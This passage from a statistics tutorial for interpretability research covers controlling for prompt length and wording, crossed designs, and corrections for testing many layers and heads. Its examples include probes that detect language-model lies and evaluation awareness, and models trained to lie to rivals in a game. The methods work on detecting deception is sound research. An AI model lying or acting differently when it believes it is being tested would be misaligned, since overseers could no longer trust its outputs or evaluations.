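| 0.90 | 0.09 | 82% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

If an effect is due entirely to word length, a mediocre control for length would reduce it by a third to a half. A very poor control would hardly reduce it at all, so a small drop is reassuring only if the control is good. If the control is excellent, a drop of only a half is evidence that the effect is partly real.

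The proposition counts are an example of how the rule can mislead. Adjusting for token count reduced the three probes' correlations by 41% to 48%, well within the rule's suspicious range. But Li and colleagues could measure token count exactly, and the probes still ordered equal-length pairs correctly about 70% of the time. Part of the drop may also be overadjustment, since sentences are often long because they express many propositions.

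The warning matters more when the control is only a proxy for the real confound. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, controlling for word frequency reduced the effect in phrases by 42%. The remaining estimate of −0.146 has a confidence interval that excludes zero (−0.185 to −0.108), but the interval reflects only the variation between models. Published word frequencies also only approximate those in each model's training data, so a better measure could reduce the effect further.

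## Building data in which length and wording cannot explain the result

Adjusting for length works only if length varies among items that share the property of interest. Suppose a researcher compares 100 honest prompts of 20 tokens each with 100 prompts of 50 tokens each that tell a model to lie. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

| | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 100 | 0 |
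| Lie | 0 | 100 |

If all the honest prompts have one length and all the lies another, a regression on lying and length cannot separate their effects. When some measure of the activations averages 0.16 for honest prompts and 0.24 for lies, the regression can determine only that the two effects add up to 0.08. Lying might account for all of it, or length might, or lying might contribute 0.20 and length −0.12. Every split fits equally well, and a thousand more prompts of the same two kinds would not show which is right. Many statistics programs drop one of the two variables in this situation, which attributes the whole difference to the other.

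If the lengths vary a little, say from 15 to 25 tokens for honest prompts and from 45 to 55 for lies, the regression can estimate the effect of length. But it does so from small differences within each group and assumes that the trend continues across the gap, where there are no data. Length separates the two kinds of prompt completely in this example, whereas Di Cicco could adjust for prompt length because length alone only weakly predicted whether a program would pass its tests.

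The remedy is to collect data for the missing combinations, long honest prompts and short lies. Suppose these average 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for short honest prompts and 0.24 for long lies. Greater length then adds 0.02 for both honest prompts and lies, and lying adds 0.06 at both lengths. Three of the four combinations are enough to estimate the two effects if they are additive, and researchers can use the fourth to test whether they are.

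### Padding the shorter prompts

*Rift* filled one of these cells by padding honest prompts. Its measure, residual rank, describes how much of a prompt's activations lies outside their main directions. The activations at one layer form a matrix with one row per token, and the singular values of this matrix give its size along successive directions, from the largest to the smallest. Then

residual rank = 1 − (sum of the 8 largest singular values) / (sum of all singular values)

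and the study averages this over layers. A matrix has no more non-zero singular values than it has rows, so a prompt of eight tokens or fewer always scores zero, and longer prompts have room to score higher.

The experiment used 20 geographical facts and one 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The honest prompts were plain questions, while the lie prompts were longer because they set up a fiction game in which the correct answer counted as wrong. The researcher added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of each honest prompt until the token counts matched.

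| Prompts | Residual rank | Lies relative to this value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.160 | 1.489 |
| Honest, padded | 0.179 | 1.326 |
| Lie | 0.238 | – |

Padding reduced the difference by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059, and the lie still scored higher on all 20 facts.

If lies and honest answers were equally likely to score higher, lies would score higher in all 20 comparisons about once in a million studies, so chance is not a plausible explanation, even with so few facts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such facts on which the lie scores higher runs from 83% to 100%, but it covers only similar facts, in this model, with these two templates. Every lie prompt contained the fiction-game wording and no honest prompt did, so the effect of lying cannot be separated from the effect of the wording. Testing more facts would not fix this, but adding a fiction game in which the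 model has to give the correct answer would help.

Padding also created a new difference, because only the honest prompts now contained a run of identical tokens. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that the first attention layer of LLaMA-2 cannot distinguish a long run of one token from the first token of a text. Later neurons then give the repeated tokens the very large activations normally found only on the first token, and other tokens attend to them heavily. The runs in that study were mostly hundreds of tokens long, but shorter runs can also have an effect. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in the sentence that followed. In 12 of 13 models, the average probability rose at first but began to fall before the thirtieth copy. In the models that predict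 the next token, the repeated block also received a growing share of attention.

*Rift* may have the same problem. In another experiment, a probe trained on Qwen activations detected lies in Microsoft's Phi-3 with an AUROC of 0.96, but after padding the AUROC fell to nearly 0. The study does not establish whether length had produced the original result or padding had disrupted it. Padding is probably at least partly responsible for the drop, because removing a length cue should leave a probe near 0.5, whereas a score near 0 means that it ranks the prompts backwards.

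Repeated filler may also correct too little for length, because copies of one token tend to have similar activations and so add fewer new directions to the matrix than the same number of ordinary words would. Some of the remaining ratio of 1.326 may therefore come from length. Varied, irrelevant sentences would be better filler, preferably in both kinds of prompt and in several versions. The researcher could also compute the measure only over tokens that both prompts share, such as the question, although those tokens still receive information from the text before them.

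### Matching and crossing

Matching avoids filler by choosing items that are already alike. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts with similar style, length and topic. Each pair presented the same task, once as a user's request and once as a test. Such pairs take effort to write, and 16 cover few of the ways tests differ from ordinary use. A probe trained on them may also detect words like "benchmark" rather than anything more general.

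Researchers who use existing texts can instead match the distributions of length. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) compared benchmark questions, which had a median length of 248 characters, with real requests to a chatbot, which had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and, for each band, drew as many requests of similar length as there were questions, which gave 1,076 texts of each kind. However, the selected requests are longer than typical ones, so the results may not apply to ordinary short requests.

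Even after matching on length, format was still a confound, because the benchmark questions had rigid formats such as multiple choice and the requests were free-form. Devbunova therefore varied purpose and format independently. She used a language model to rewrite chatbot requests as benchmark questions, and took the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark as free-form test material. The table gives the share of each group that two probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

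| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Probe trained on the two original groups | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Chatbot requests | Use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Use | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | Test | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |

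The first probe's classifications tracked format almost perfectly but did not respond to tone. When the rewriting made requests sound academic but kept their structure, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

Crossing is difficult because there is usually a reason the empty cells are empty, and the items that fill them can be artificial. Some of the rewritten requests contained answers that the rewriting model had added. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the first probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten multiple-choice requests as tests. The two new groups also differed in length from the original ones. The opening line of a dialogue need not indicate a test, so the second probe may have reached 100% by recognising the dataset. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the first probe detected format, but much weaker evidence that the second detected purpose.

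### Irrelevant text of similar size

Some experiments add text to a model's input, so the two conditions cannot have the same length. The researcher can then compare the added text with irrelevant text of similar length. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) did this in *How Context Shapes Truth*, a study of how background text changes a model's representation of whether a statement is true. For each statement, they recorded the model's activations just before it gave the true answer and just before it gave the false one, and called the difference the truth vector. They then measured how much the context changed this vector's direction and magnitude.

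They used four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and eight datasets, in which the average context had between 51 and 658 words. They compared each relevant context with five kinds of irrelevant text:

- strings of random characters
- random English words
- grammatical sentences without meaning
- paragraphs from Wikipedia
- contexts that belonged to other statements in the same dataset

The first four controls had the same number of words as the relevant context, but probably not the same number of tokens, because tokenizers split random characters into many pieces. The borrowed contexts matched the relevant contexts in length only across the whole dataset, not for each statement. They are still the most demanding control, because they share the genre and often the subject of the relevant contexts.

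The design gives 4 × 8 × 5 = 160 comparisons for each measure, all at the final layer. Relevant text turned the truth vector significantly more than irrelevant text in 62 comparisons, and in 43 after correcting for 160 tests. The two larger models accounted for 39 of those 43. Only 7 of the 32 comparisons against borrowed contexts remained significant. In the two smaller models, irrelevant text turned the vector more in 49 of 80 comparisons, but the tests were one-sided and could detect only larger effects of relevant text.

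The results for magnitude were more consistent, with 121 of 160 comparisons significant before correction. The published results corrected for 160 tests show the same 121 as significant. This is probably a mistake, since correcting for all 320 tests removes 12 of them, leaving 109 still significant. Adarsh and colleagues conclude that relevant context generally changes either the direction or the magnitude more than irrelevant context does. This criterion is lenient because each comparison has two chances to meet it.

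Adarsh and colleagues report that contexts contradicting a model's knowledge turn the truth vector more than contexts agreeing with it. The contradicting contexts were also longer, averaging 82 words compared with 51. But when each type was compared with the same number of random words in Llama-3.1-8B, the contradicting contexts turned the vector 22 degrees more than the random words, and the agreeing contexts only 2.5 degrees more. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in that model.

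### Truth labels that coincide with another label

The same two empty cells can occur without any difference in length. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies them in a game where the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit always equals the answer the game prescribes, so a probe trained on these trials to predict the truth receives the same labels as one trained to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it, because the probe does detect a real signal.

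On rival trials, the truth label and the prescribed-answer label are opposites, so any probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 minus its AUROC for the truth. A probe that scores 0.01 for truth therefore scores 0.99 for the prescribed answer. Because a probe with a truth score far below chance may be following the prescribed answer, the score alone doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

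Jayabahu redesigned the data in two ways. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed on every trial, so the letter no longer revealed the answer. Jayabahu also trained a second set of probes on both ally and rival trials, which together cover all four combinations of true bit and prescribed answer. The models had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with rewards for their answers. The table gives each probe's AUROC for truth at the final layer, on about 150 unseen rival trials.

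| Model | Behaviour with rivals | Trained on ally trials | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three training runs | Always lies | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Always lies | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Almost always lies | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different training settings | Always gives the same value | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Always gives the same value | 0.969 | 1.000 |

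In the last two rows, the probes trained on ally trials mostly followed the truth, although their labels were just as ambiguous. When labels are aliased, neither the training data nor ordinary validation can show which label a probe will follow. For one wording of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

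The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples (700 instead of 350), and Jayabahu did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. They do show that a linear probe can recover the bit, but the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input. In another version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. The probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying in that version.

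Training on both kinds of trial requires examples of lies with known labels, and these may be rare. Many lie detectors learn from responses labelled by the instruction, honest or deceptive, rather than by what the model did. If the two instructions are equally common, the instruction and the actual lying agree at a rate of

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

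If a model never lies under the first instruction and lies 89% of the time under the second, the labels agree in 94.5% of trials. Collecting 25 cases in which they disagree takes about 455 trials. At 99% agreement it takes 2,500, and at 100% it is impossible.

### Lie detectors on data with the confound reversed

A researcher who cannot retrain a probe can test it on data where the confound has the opposite relation to the property. A probe that follows only the confound will score near 1 on the original data and near 0 on the reversed data. The researcher needs both results, because the reversed data are also missing two combinations of the confound and the property.

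von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes and an adapted version of one of them. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half given as an ordinary assistant and half in the role of a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In these data the system prompt, the instruction that sets up the conversation, predicts perfectly whether the answer is true. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same persona prompt.

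That change removes one confound and reverses two others, since the true answer is now less probable and goes against the persona. Three further datasets each reversed one suspected confound. In the first (200 answers), earlier rounds of a game rewarded false answers and so made them more probable. In the second (200 answers), the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief. In the third (400 answers), the true answers broke the prompt's instructions. When the prompt required an answer in square brackets, the correct sum appeared in round brackets and a wrong sum in square ones.

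On Llama 3.3 70B, eight of the nine probes scored below 0.4 in the compliance test. The ninth scored 0.956, but it had ranked the original answers backwards, with an AUROC of 0.196. The table shows four of these nine probes and a new one.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Statements after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
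| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 when the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, so inserting answers that the model would not have given does not by itself explain the low scores in the second column.

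The new probe in the last row was trained on data that filled in some of the missing combinations. In a forced-opposite question, the system prompt might tell the model always to answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers and label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the instruction and is very improbable. Another version added such questions only about cities and translations, with no new subject area, and did equally well, so the improvement probably came from the questions rather than the new subject area.

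von Klinski and colleagues designed the new training data to break the link with compliance and probability, so perfect scores on those two tests are unsurprising. The scores on the persona data are better evidence, because the probe had not trained on personas. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three reversed datasets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Some other confound, which the researchers have not identified, must be affecting it.

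## Testing many layers, heads and features at once

Testing many layers, heads or features makes false positives more likely, even when the data are carefully matched. Suppose a researcher tests a probe for concreteness at each of 32 layers in a model that does not encode it. If the tests are independent and each uses the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Testing 1,024 attention heads in the same way would produce about 51 false positives on average. The dead-salmon fMRI scan made this error of running many tests without correction famous.

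### Corrections for the number of tests

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Suppose tests of five attention heads give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.2.

The **Bonferroni correction** compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, which is 0.01 here. Two heads pass. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5% even if the tests are correlated, because the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the tests' separate false-positive probabilities.

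**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cut-off. Three heads pass, since the third p-value, 0.012, is below 0.0167 but the fourth, 0.03, is above 0.025.

**Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate. It compares the smallest p-value with a cut-off of 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Here that is the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.03, which is below its cut-off of 0.04, so four heads pass.

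| p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.008 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.02 |
| 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.0167 | 0.03 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Heads that pass | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Holm gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer null hypotheses, so Bonferroni's main advantage is that readers can do the correction by mental arithmetic. Benjamini-Hochberg suits screening studies that follow up their significant heads with further experiments, because a few false positives do little harm there. Its guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones. The guarantee covers the whole list of discoveries but not a subset chosen afterwards. If 100 heads pass and about five are false positives, all five could be among the six heads that a paper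 discusses.

With enough data, correcting for multiple comparisons may remove almost no results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) measured how an instruction changed the attention that 96 heads paid to a passage, and the change remained significant in 94 of them at a false discovery rate of 5%. The study therefore compared the layer of interest with three control layers. Attention to the passage increased in 23 of 24 heads in the layer of interest, but it also increased in 21 and 20 of the 24 heads in two of the control layers, so the effect was not specific to the layer of interest.

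The problem is larger for sparse autoencoders, because a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy correlates with the other features as the original does, but adds no information about the property under study. A feature with no real relation to the property is equally likely to have a higher or lower importance score than its copy. The number of copies that outscore their features by at least a given margin therefore estimates the number of false discoveries among the features that outscore their copies by at least that margin. If 40 features and one copy meet the margin, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/40, or 5%, where the added 1 makes the estimate more cautious. The method needs an accurate description of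 how the features are distributed. Copies drawn from a normal distribution, a common choice, may fit poorly because most autoencoder features are zero most of the time.

### Which tests to count

A correction for multiple comparisons applies to a family of tests, and researchers must use judgment to decide which tests belong to it. A workable rule is to include every test that could have supported the same claim. If the researchers would have claimed that a model encodes concreteness after a significant result at any layer, the family includes the tests at every layer, along with those for any other prompts and types of probe they tried. Readers can judge the choice of family only if the paper reports the number of tests and explains why those tests were included.

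Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, chose their family of tests before they saw the results. They probed a model that predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them. They compared four groups of proteins on three sets of activations, which gave 18 contrasts, and applied Holm's correction to all 18. Nine contrasts survived, all involving the same group. Correcting only for the contrasts with that group would have halved the family, but the researchers rejected this option because it would have meant choosing the family based on its results.

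A p-value can change a good deal with the number of analyses searched. In *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma 4 31B, four heads selected by removing heads and measuring the damage were all among the 38 heads, out of 192, that scored highest for copying text. Four heads drawn at random would all fall in the top 38 with a probability of 0.0013. But the researchers could also have used either of two other scores, or set the cutoff at 30 or 50 heads. When they accounted for these options by keeping the best result from any combination of score and cutoff for each shuffle of the data, the p-value was 0.0133, which is ten times as large but still significant.

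Corrections also require more permutations or random controls. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compared each set of attention heads in models that process images and text with 20 random sets, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. Holm's correction for the study's 12 settings requires at least one p-value of 0.0042 or less, so no result could have passed, however strong the effect. Each comparison would have needed at least 239 random sets.

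### Why neighbouring layers give similar results

Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the activations after layer 12 consist largely of those after layer 11, and probes trained on the two tend to make the same errors. Testing 32 layers therefore produces at least one false positive less often than 32 independent tests would, so Bonferroni and Holm corrections are stricter than necessary. When a false positive does occur, neighboring layers are likely to be significant too.

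Papers often treat a run of significant layers as confirmation, or report the layer where the run begins as where a property emerges. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues measured how often this produces false positives in their 48-layer protein model. They shuffled the labels within each protein, used the same shuffle at every layer, and recorded how often the resulting curves satisfied three rules. The middle column below gives the rates expected if the layers were independent.

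| Rule for declaring a signal | If layers were independent | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| One layer above the 5% threshold | 91% | about 70% |
| Three layers in a row | 0.5% | 12% to 17% |
| Five layers in a row | 0.001% | 4% to 7% |

Because the layers here were correlated, chance alone produced three significant layers in a row in about one curve out of seven. Such a run would be strong evidence if the layers were independent. In simulated curves with a weak signal that began at layer 20, the three-layer rule placed the start at layer 1, while the five-layer rule placed it correctly. The necessary run length depends on how strongly a particular model's layers are correlated, so five may not be right for other models.

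### The max-statistic test

A permutation test can account for the correlation between layers without estimating it. To test whether any of 32 layers encodes concreteness, the researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Compute the probe's score at every layer and record the highest.
2. Shuffle the concreteness ratings among the nouns, keeping all sentences with the same noun together.
3. Repeat the whole analysis at every layer with this one shuffle, including any choice of settings, and record the highest score.
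4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 998 times, with a new shuffle each time, for 999 shuffled maxima.
5. Add 1 to the number of shuffled maxima that equal or exceed the observed maximum, and divide by 1,000. This is the p-value.

The observed maximum and the shuffled maxima come from equally wide searches, so the comparison is fair. Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If all 32 layers gave identical scores, the test would be no stricter than testing one layer at 0.05. If they were independent, a layer would need a p-value of about 0.0016 or lower, which is close to Bonferroni's cut-off. For real models, the threshold falls between these two values.

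The researcher can also compare every other layer's score with the same list of maxima to see which layers are significant after correction. The scores need a common scale, because otherwise a layer whose scores vary more under shuffling will supply most of the maxima and make the test too strict for the rest. Dividing each layer's scores by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores usually fixes this.

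*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applied the test to a probe that separates true from false statements. Because the data came in pairs, each shuffle randomly swapped the labels within pairs. The researchers then repeated the search over 29 layers for each shuffle. None of the 200 shuffled maxima reached the observed maximum, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005.

Testing a probe against shuffled labels can mean retraining it hundreds of times at every layer, but some linear probes allow a shortcut. In ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the held-out predictions equal a matrix times the labels, and the matrix does not depend on the labels, so the researcher can compute it once per layer and reuse it for every shuffle. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop. Logistic regression has no such shortcut. The study's main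 test does not search over layers, because it uses a single number that the researchers defined in advance.

Even after correction for the search, a probe that detects only word length will still score higher on the real ratings than on shuffled ones, because the correction does not strengthen a weak null hypothesis. The max-statistic test also works with stricter comparisons, such as the highest score across the layers of each of 100 random networks.

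### The best layer's score is too high

Even when the result at the best layer is significant, its score tends to overstate the effect, because the highest score is usually partly due to chance. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30 at all 32 layers and the researcher tests the probes on 200 nouns, so each measured correlation has a standard error of about 0.065. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 correlations would average about 0.43. Correlated errors reduce this inflation but rarely remove it.

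The inflation in the best score grows slowly with the number of candidates. The highest of 32 independent errors averages about 2.1 standard deviations above zero, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. A model with more layers or heads therefore has a higher best score on average, even if nothing about it is better.

The Platonic representation hypothesis, a prominent claim from 2024, holds that different networks represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable. To measure the similarity of two networks, researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that in simulations with unrelated networks, the best match rose as the networks became deeper, so the reported convergence may partly reflect the number of layers compared. Correcting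 each pair of layers separately did not stop the rise, but comparing the best match with the best matches from shuffled data did.

Gröger and colleagues then applied their correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the items, the correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models give the same item the same nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The correction also removes inflation from longer activation vectors, so the search over layers accounts for only part of the drop.

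To get a fair estimate, the researcher can choose the layer on one part of the data and score it on another. In the example above, the layer that does best on 100 of the nouns will average 0.30 on the other 100, because the chance variation that raised its score on the first 100 does not affect the rest. The two parts must not share nouns or templates, for the same reasons as in cross-validation. Splitting the data makes both the choice and the score less precise, so researchers usually repeat the procedure with many random splits and report the average or median score.

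Comparing the largest shift in one group of heads with the median shift in another exaggerates the difference, because it sets a selected head against unselected ones. *Gathered, Not Admitted* compares its layer of interest with the control layers in three ways. The largest shift in the layer of interest was 4.5 times the median shift of the control heads, but 1.16 times the largest control shift. The ratio of the medians was 1.90, and the study uses this figure.

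### Demographic groups in Mistral-7B

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) combines most of these methods in one study. When researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, the answers barely differ between demographic groups. Robbani asked whether the model lacks information about the groups or has it but does not use it.

The survey data came from Pew, an American polling organisation, and covered 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. The groups fell into six types, one for each pair of attributes used. Within each type, Robbani used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between the groups' real answers with the distances between the model's activations for prompts describing those groups.

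Robbani computed this correlation at 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B: 33 points along the residual stream, 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward outputs. Robbani then ran a max-statistic test, shuffling the group labels 2,000 times and recording the best head's correlation each time. In the shuffled data, this correlation averaged 0.21 to 0.32, depending on the type, and its 95th percentile was 0.34 to 0.46. A correlation of 0.40 would look impressive for a head chosen in advance, but it can be unremarkable for the best of 1,024. The observed maxima were significant for all six types, with p-values below 0.0005 for four types and p-values of 0.0025 and 0.0155 for the other two.

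| Type of group | Best point in the residual stream | Best head | Best head, held out | Head 16 in layer 11, adjusted for wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.59 to 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.41 to 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.41 | 0.37 |
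| Race and religion | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.32 | 0.23 |

The held-out column combines two methods. The first uses three wordings of the prompt to choose the head and a fourth to score it. The second uses half the groups to choose the head and the other half to score it, repeated over 200 splits. Splitting the groups is stricter, because a head that arranges the same 30 groups correctly by chance will probably do so under a fourth wording too. The splits also show how stable the choice is. For religion and party, the same head was chosen in 87 of the 200 splits, but for race and religion no head was chosen more than 22 times, so the location of the best head means little in that case.

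The second and third columns of the table are not directly comparable, because one gives the best of 33 candidates and the other the best of 1,024. A head's output also has only 128 dimensions, while the residual stream has 4,096. Robbani therefore added 1,024 random 128-dimensional projections of the residual stream and put all three sets through the same held-out selection. The heads still did clearly better for five types. For religion and party, they scored 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the residual stream and 0.18 for the projections. For education and income, the three were nearly equal.

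Head 16 in layer 11 had appeared among the ten best heads for several types. When this head was used for all six types, the correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.67, with p-values below 0.001 before the adjustment for wording. Robbani acknowledges that fixing the head does not correct for how it was originally chosen. The paper also reports that the result survives a Bonferroni correction for all 1,024 heads. The 1,000 permutations alone cannot establish this, because the smallest p-value they can produce is about 0.001 and the corrected cut-off is 0.00005.

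The match could also come from the wording of the prompts, which differed only in the names of the groups. Names such as "30–49" and "50–64" resemble each other, and so do the opinions of neighbouring age groups. Robbani measured the similarity of the names with a small separate language model, and this similarity correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. The last column of the table gives the partial correlations for the fixed head after controlling for name similarity. The correlation for education and income fell from 0.67 to 0.35, presumably because their names form ordered scales. The correlation for race and religion was no longer significant (p = 0.056).

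Measurement error limits how high these correlations can be. On average, two noisy measurements of the same thing correlate at no more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The survey distances had a reliability of at least 0.985 and the model's distances between 0.72 and 0.94, which gives ceilings of 0.84 to 0.96. The fixed head's correlations were 39% to 74% of their ceilings, so measurement error does not explain most of the mismatch.

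Robbani repeated the search in Qwen3-8B and two versions of it trained further to imitate human behaviour. Five of the six types passed the max-statistic test in all three models, with p-values of 0.0025 or less. The sixth, race and religion, failed in all three. A different head, in layer 33, did well across types. The three models share most of their training, so this is closer to one replication than to three.

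### From 0.0005 to 0.066 to 0.0020

Robbani then used activation patching to test whether the model's answers depend on this information. In each of the 32 layers in turn, the patch replaced the output of all 32 heads, at the token that gives the group's identity, with the output for another group. The score was how much closer the predicted answers moved to the other group's real answers. Each type had 240 items, with 12 pairs of groups and 20 questions per pair. The max-statistic test flipped signs at random, with the same flip at every layer.

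| Type of group | Best layer, 240 items | Best layer, 12 pairs | Layer 11, 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 0.0150 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.0355 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
| Education and income | 0.1425 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.1770 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

The p-values in the first two columns are corrected for searching 32 layers. Four types are significant when the test treats the 240 items as independent, but none is when it flips signs for whole pairs. The pair is the right unit because its 20 questions share the same two groups. Correcting for the layer search did not correct for treating those questions as independent.

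For race and ideology, layer 11 was the best layer, so the p-values of 0.066 and 0.0020 describe the same measurement. The first is larger because the max-statistic test corrects for picking the best of 32 layers. Robbani had chosen layer 11 from the earlier map of correlations, before patching this type, so the test at that layer needs no such correction. Multiplying 0.0020 by 32 gives about 0.063, so the max-statistic test gained nothing over Bonferroni here. Presumably, the effects of patching varied more across layers than the similarity of the layers' activations would suggest.

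The p-value of 0.0020 still needs a correction for the number of planned tests. Robbani counts 12 tests, six types at each of layers 11 and 1, which gives a cut-off of 0.0042. Including another 24 tests from an earlier patching experiment would lower the cut-off to 0.0014, and the result would not meet it. Counting those tests separately is defensible because that experiment did not include race and ideology, but a result that depends on this choice needs replication.

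Race and ideology has one of the weakest maps, while the types with the strongest maps showed no effect that survived correction. Robbani concludes that having an accurate map and using it are separate properties of the model. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the map. With only six types, a rank correlation between map accuracy and use would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relation. All the effects were also small, and even replacing the whole identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their average error.

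Robbani lists further limits. The patching covered only Mistral-7B and one layer at a time, so it could miss information that the model stores across several layers. The study took answers from the probabilities of the option letters, which may differ from what the model would write freely. The map also weakened for five types when the prompt contained a survey question, dropping from 0.67 to 0.10 for education and income. Future studies would benefit more from adding pairs of groups than from adding questions.

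### Comparing layers with brain scans

A correction for multiple comparisons can be valid within each part of an analysis without covering the analysis as a whole. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, used the activations of a multilingual BERT model to predict brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince* (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). Earlier studies had reported that later layers match brain regions that handle more abstract processing, and the researchers tested for this pattern.

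For each pair of the 12 layers, one study tested the difference in prediction accuracy at 416 brain regions with a sign-flip test across listeners. It applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the 416 p-values separately for each pair. Twelve layers form 66 pairs, so the three languages required 198 separate corrections covering 82,368 tests. Even if no layers differed anywhere, each correction would have up to a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive, so about three pairs per language could show a spurious difference.

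The pairs also overlap, so if layer 5 happens to do badly in one group of listeners, it may appear to differ from many of the other 11 layers at once, which would look like a pattern. In Mandarin, Yang and colleagues found that layers 5 and 6 differed from layers 10 to 12 in a small set of regions. Chance could have produced this cluster even with their corrections. One remedy would be to flip the sign of each listener's differences for all pairs and regions together, then compare every observed difference with the largest one from each flip.

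The gap matters much less for the study's main conclusion, that most layers predict brain activity about equally well, because a stricter correction would leave even fewer significant differences.

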